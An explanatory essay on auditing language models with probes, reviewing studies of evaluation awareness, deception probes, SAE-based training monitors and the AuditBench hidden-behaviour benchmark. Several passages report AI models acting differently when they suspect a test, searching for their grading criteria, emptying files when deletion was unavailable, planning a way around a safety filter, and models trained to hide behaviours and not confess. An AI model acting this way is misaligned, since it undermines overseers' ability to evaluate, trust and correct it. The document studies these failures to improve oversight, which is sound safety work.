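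The figure comes from an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the same model that Anthropic trained to describe the content of a single activation in words. Anthropic applied it to the activation at the colon after "Assistant", where the model's turn begins, and graded whether each description suggested a test. It had already used a language model to remove transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

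The percentage depends heavily on what one counts.

| Unit | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| One turn by the model | 7.6%, plus 9.4% ambiguous |
| One conversation, as the model sees it | 28.7%, counting only unspoken awareness |
| One full investigation, which can include several conversations | More than half |

The 29% in the summary matches the figure for single conversations, so "transcripts" there probably doesn't mean full investigations. Anthropic notes that the share for full investigations may be high partly because some end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation openly.

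As a control, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to 465 transcripts of its staff's ordinary coding work. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of awareness, so at most 1.5% of these transcripts contained a false alarm. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes. In one of the test scenarios, a user asks the model to buy enriched uranium on a darknet marketplace. Nearly all text like that comes from fiction or tests, and the verbalizer is a language model that could have learned this. It may therefore infer "safety evaluation" from an activation that only represents uranium and a darknet marketplace. Real conversations about dangerous subjects would be a better control than coding.

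Anthropic also built a simpler probe from two sets of prompts. Both sets described the same situations, but only one explicitly called them tests. The probe was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. It was "somewhat noisy" and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer. It may respond to the vocabulary of testing, since that is how the two sets differ.

Anthropic is more confident about transcripts that both methods flagged, and it presents four of them. But two unrelated methods would sometimes flag the same turns by chance. If one flags the top 5% of turns and the other flags 7.6%, both would flag about 38 turns in 10,000. The weak correlation is therefore more informative than the four examples.

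Anthropic suppressed three directions in an earlier version of the model, which it had derived from prompts about recognising tests, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly as cooperation with misuse, but stayed below the rates of two previous models. Suppressing directions derived from neutral sentence pairs, such as a train arriving or leaving, had smaller or non-significant effects. This suggests that the model's behaviour depends somewhat on the three directions. It doesn't validate the 29%, because that figure came from the verbalizer.

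Anthropic concludes that the rate is low enough, alongside its other evidence, to give a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in extreme situations. The rate adds little support for that conclusion, because a model could behave much worse in the other 71% of conversations if it treated them as real. The small effect of the intervention is more useful evidence, as is the lack of any obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios with the most awareness and the rest.

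### Features named after deception and emotion

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor training. It used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts it had chosen in advance, including deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored). It then flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. A pipeline based on Claude models removed groups of transcripts where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

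In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. The search is visible in the transcript, so the finding would hold even if the feature were mislabeled.

Other findings depend on whether the feature's name is right. In a second episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. While it planned this, a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic takes this to mean that the model represented its workaround as morally wrong. But a feature that represents damage or apologies might also be active there, so we can't tell from the transcript which name is right.

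In a third episode, which Anthropic interpreted more carefully, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a permissions setting, and the model planned a way around it. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

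Anthropic found directions for emotions by comparing the model's activations on stories whose characters feel a given emotion. It then added these directions to the model's activations just before points where the model had taken a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission. Adding directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but it is less certain that they represent the emotions they are named after. A direction that separates acting immediately from stopping to think would have the same effect, and Anthropic itself offers a similar explanation.

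### The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports awareness of tests in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the 43% figure in detail.

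We can't conclude that awareness rose from 29% to 43%, because the method of measuring it changed. For the new figure, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A transcript counts only if it scores at least 6, which requires the internal readings to connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model.

That makes the new figure partly a use claim. But a judge can see only that the awareness and the choice occurred together, not what the model would have done without the awareness. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

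A small behavioural experiment gives a more direct answer, without assuming what any direction or feature represents. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative, since they come from a single task, and telling a model that it is being tested may not have the same effect as letting it work this out.

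### Equally accurate scores can measure different things

One way to test a name is to look for an attribute that often accompanies the concept and could explain the probe's results instead. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls such an attribute a nuisance and uses a simple example to show why accuracy can't detect it. Let $T$ be the target and $N$ the nuisance, each either 0 or 1, and compare the scores

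$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Suppose $T$ is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, $N$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Under $s_2$, female nurses score 0, male nurses 0.5, female surgeons 1 and male surgeons 1.5. Every surgeon scores higher than every nurse, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ both have an AUROC of 1. But changing a person's gender changes $s_2$ by 0.5, half the gap between a nurse and a surgeon of the same gender, and leaves $s_1$ unchanged.

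To find out how much this matters in practice, Klein trained 70 linear probes per task on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer and the fitting method. In the main condition, target and nuisance were linked in 90% of the training data. For example, 90% of surgeons were men and 90% of nurses were women. Klein then edited texts to change only the nuisance, such as the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two language models had to agree that each edit changed only what it was meant to. Placebo edits swapped neutral words for synonyms. Sensitivity is the average change in score divided by the average gap between the two classes.

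On the occupation task, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were statistically equivalent to the best one, whose AUROC was .998. Gender edits moved their scores by .09 to .42 of the gap between surgeons and nurses. On restaurant reviews, rewriting only the comments about food moved the scores of equally accurate "service" probes by .54 to .83 of the gap, so some probes practically measured food as well. Placebo edits had little effect on any task.

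The training data seem to matter more than natural associations. Negation is about twice as common in negative product reviews as in positive ones, while first-person language is equally common in both. But when Klein linked each to sentiment in the training data, probes became more sensitive to first-person language than to negation. With unlinked training data, most of the systematic effect disappeared, although it could still reach .28 for Qwen on the restaurant reviews.

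An auditor who has labels for the nuisance can reduce the problem. She can choose the probe that is most accurate on the conflicting cases, such as female surgeons and male nurses, or remove the directions that encode the nuisance before fitting the probe. The table gives the average sensitivity for Qwen.

| Target and nuisance | Probe with best overall accuracy | Probe with best accuracy on conflicting cases | Same rule, nuisance removal allowed | AUROC lost with nuisance removal |
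|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service; opinion of food | .69 | .54 | .34 | .007 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | .22 | .13 | .03 | .002 |
| Negative review; negation | .04 | .04 | .00 | .000 |
| Negative review; first person | .17 | .11 | .07 | .002 |

The remedy reduces accuracy only slightly. Its main drawback is the work of collecting the labels, and it only works for nuisances that someone has thought of. The sensitivity for food is also still large, at .34. Klein tested only linear probes that had labels for the target, so an unlabelled mixture might do better or worse.

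The auditor can run the same kind of test on her "self-harm" component. She rewrites first-person requests to be about another person, keeps the subject and length the same, and measures how far the component's log-odds move relative to the gap between groups. Log-odds are better than posterior probabilities because a probability can stay near 1 even when the log-odds change a lot. If the edits move a request halfway out of the group and placebo edits don't, the group partly reflects first-person language.

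### Is deception one concept?

Even a probe without nuisances can mislead an audit if its name covers several different things. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this for deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes on simple factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. Each statement is the same under both instructions, and they withheld its last few tokens from the probe, so the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction.

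Researchers trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction, layer, statements and tokens. The instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. On a larger Llama model, the instruction accounted for 71.0%. What a "deception probe" detects therefore depends largely on how the researcher described deception.

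To see whether different kinds of deception need different probes, the researchers wrote instructions for 16 types, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and lying under pressure, plus seven controls without deception. They tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of .689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached .721. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset gave .797.

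The last figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the test results. If all 23 probes were equally good and chance errors in their scores had a standard deviation of .03, the best would still look about .06 better than average. That is too small to explain the largest gain, which came on a dataset in which models contradict facts they know. The standard probe scored .374 there, which means it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones, while a probe for lying under pressure scored .697. The researchers also report that matched probes often beat the standard one on synthetic data where the type of deception was known in advance.

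The difference between instructed and spontaneous lies matters more for audits. Researchers often train deception probes on models they have told to lie, but an auditor wants to catch lies that nobody asked for. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) collected both kinds from Llama-3.1-70B, using scenarios that either instructed the model to deceive or gave it an incentive to. In the model's replies, the directions for the two settings had a cosine of .52 for fabrication and .44 for omission. Both values are far above chance (.01), but most of each direction is not shared with the other.

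A probe trained on instructed deception separated spontaneous deception from honesty with 89% balanced accuracy, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when probes had to identify the type of deception.

| Training data, tested on spontaneous replies | Fabrications recognised | Omissions recognised | Honest replies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous deception | 93% | 77% | 95% |
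| Instructed deception | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

An auditor who validated the second probe on instructed lies would have found 100% accuracy for all three categories, then missed most of the deception in real conversations. The study covers one model and used a language model to label the spontaneous replies, so the exact figures may not carry over.

Confidence may be another concept that splits into separate quantities. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared models' stated confidence, the agreement among their sampled answers, and a probe trained to predict that agreement. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two (.09), and it varied with the wording of the question. An audit that reports "the model's confidence" therefore has to specify which of these it measured.

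### How the number of subtypes changes the verdict

Suppose a policy requires a chat model to offer a helpline in at least 80% of its refusals of self-harm requests. The auditor's four-group mixture has a "self-harm" group of 400 requests, and 340 of the replies (85%) offer a helpline, so the model passes.

With five groups, the mixture divides these requests into 300 about the user and 100 about someone else. The model offers a helpline in 290 of the first set (97%) but only 50 of the second (50%), so it fails for requests about other people. With three groups, the self-harm requests are merged with 1,600 requests about violence, 80 of which get a helpline, and the rate for the merged group is 21%. The verdict depends on the number of groups, even though the model's replies are the same.

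Because the data often don't determine the number of groups, the auditor should choose the subtypes based on the purpose of the audit. If failing to help people who are worried about a friend would be a serious fault, she should look at those requests separately, whether or not they form a cluster. She should choose the subtypes before seeing the results, because otherwise she could search for a division that makes the model pass or fail.

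Subtypes also affect detection rates. If a deception probe catches 90% of common lies but only 20% of a dangerous type that makes up a tenth of all lies, its overall detection rate is 83%, which hides how often it misses the dangerous type. Using a separate probe for each type would reveal this but create more false alarms. If 16 independent probes each flag 5% of honest conversations, together they flag 56%. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each probe could flag only about 0.3%. Real probes' false alarms overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but the auditor has to measure the combined rate.

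### Recognising a harmful request doesn't predict the reply

An audit can also fail because the probe measures the wrong stage of the process. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests gave a score of .998, and a probe for unsafe replies gave .069. Both scores were correct, but only the second would help an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves.

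A probe for harmful requests can look like a fairly good predictor of unsafe replies. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests and gives 50 unsafe replies, all to harmful requests. A probe that perfectly separates harmful from harmless requests has an AUROC of .76 for unsafe replies, even though it doesn't distinguish the harmful requests that get unsafe replies from those that don't.

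Li and colleagues compared probes with language models that judge safety. The probes were better at recognising harmful requests, with an average AUROC of .98 against .90 for the combined judges, but about equal at predicting unsafe replies (.83 and .84). The probes' advantage also depends on the baseline. Against a simple search for refusal phrases, it was about .40, and it would be easy to report only that figure. In another scenario, the length of the reply alone gave an AUROC of .995 on Llama.

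Activations can still help predict behaviour. In a separate study, the same researchers trained probes directly on whether the reply was unsafe and tested them on requests with new content. The probe for Llama had an AUROC of .983 before the model had written anything, and .973 among harmful requests alone. The figures for three other models ranged from .889 to .938. Judge models supplied the labels, so these probes predict what those models would label unsafe.

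Li and colleagues recommend eleven checks for such probes, including ones for shortcuts, reply length, transfer to new data and shuffled labels. For causal claims, they require three intervention methods to rank effects similarly, and none of their four model families met that requirement.

A baseline that sees only the text of the request is also worth including. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict from a factual question whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. The probes worked even in the first few layers, but in nine of eleven cases they did no better there than a simple classifier based on the words in the question. Their success in those layers therefore isn't evidence that the network had computed anything about its own knowledge. At their best layers, the probes beat the classifier in all eleven cases, though choosing the best of 21 depths gives them an advantage.

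### From flagged transcripts to a true rate

The share of transcripts that a probe flags isn't the share in which the concept occurs. Let $r$ be the flagged share, $p$ the true share, $s$ the share of true cases that the probe catches and $f$ the share of other transcripts that it flags by mistake. Then

$$r = sp + f(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

The table applies this to a probe that flags 29% of transcripts.

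| True cases caught | False-positive rate | Implied true rate | Flagged transcripts that are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 32% | 88% |
| 80% | 25% | 7% | 20% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 35% | 97% |
| 40% | 5% | 69% | 95% |

If the false-positive rate is 5%, the flagged share is close to the true share. If the rate is 25%, the concept is rare and four out of five flags are wrong. The third row uses the highest false-positive rate that Anthropic's coding transcripts allow, which may be too low for dramatic test scenarios.

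The last row shows that the true figure could also be much higher than 29%. The share of true cases caught is particularly hard to measure for unspoken awareness, because nobody has a reliable list of true cases. A researcher could create some by telling the model that it is taking a test, but the probe might catch these more easily than cases where the model works this out itself. Luikham's probes had a similar problem with instructed and spontaneous deception.

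Small validation sets add uncertainty. If a probe wrongly flags 5 of 100 negative transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%. If the probe catches 80% of true cases, the implied true rate could range from 26% to 34% across that interval, before allowing for uncertainty about the 80%.

The correction also matters when comparing models. As cheema reports, the flagged share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If the method caught 80% of true cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the others in both models, the true rates would be 41% and 51%. But if it wrongly flagged 15% of the others in Mythos 5.2, that model's true rate would be 43%, and most of the increase would disappear. A developer therefore has to validate the method on each model before comparing them.

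### What probes add to an investigation

A probe that is too unreliable to measure a rate can still be useful for finding cases. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain serious deception, and a probe catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,079 transcripts, and about 7% of those contain serious deception. An auditor who reads the flagged transcripts still finds 80 of the 100 cases by reading about 1% of all the transcripts. She would need to read 80,000 transcripts chosen at random to expect to find as many.

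Her conclusion then rests on what the model did in the transcripts, so the probe's name matters much less. Anthropic discovered in this way that the model was searching for grading criteria. She should also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts for some idea of what the probe misses. And she should ask whether the developer trained the model against the probe, because this could teach the model to avoid the signal rather than the behaviour. Anthropic did not use its monitoring features directly as a training signal.

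*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how much internal tools help an investigation as a whole. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, sometimes with an additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if one of the guesses was right.

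With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. White-box tools, which read or change activations, had mixed effects. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

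The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies. They needed no access to activations and succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of investigations.

White-box tools still helped in some cases. With SAE features, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation alone. Features about governance and regulation had led it to ask about AI policy. But in the same case, the agent succeeded 15 times out of 16 with two of the prompting tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE also showed relevant features, but the agent didn't work out what they meant. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it also produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

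Activations may still contain much useful information despite these results. The agent was weaker than current models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between finding evidence and using it to narrow as agents improve. The hidden behaviours came from narrow extra training, and may leave clearer traces than behaviours that emerge on their own. For now, the results favour using probes alongside extensive behavioural testing over relying on them as the main evidence that a model is safe.

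### What an audit report should state

Outsiders can only check a probe-based conclusion if the report has enough detail. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses transparency and verifiability across system cards from several developers, which shows that there is demand for such checks. For each concept that a probe defines, a report should state:

- Which of the five claims it makes: summary, distribution, training, use or naming.
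- How the researchers obtained the probe, including the examples or instructions that defined the concept, the layer and tokens, and how many alternatives they tried.
- What the percentages count (turns, conversations or full investigations), the threshold for a flag, and how many cases were ambiguous.
- Whether the probe's target is the content of a request, an internal state or the model's behaviour, and who supplied the labels.
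- Which nuisances the researchers considered, and how far edits to each one move the score compared with the gap between classes and with placebo edits.
- The results of simpler methods, including a text-only classifier, the length of the text and the best available judge model, as well as the same analysis on a random network.
- Which subtypes the concept includes, when and why the researchers chose them, the results for each, and whether a different number of subtypes would change the verdict.
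- The share of true cases caught and the false-positive rate, with their uncertainty, the kind of transcripts used to measure them, and the range of true rates they imply.
- Whether any intervention used the same probe and the same version of the model as the headline figure.
- What the model did in the flagged cases and in a random sample of unflagged ones, and which behavioural results would have changed the conclusion.
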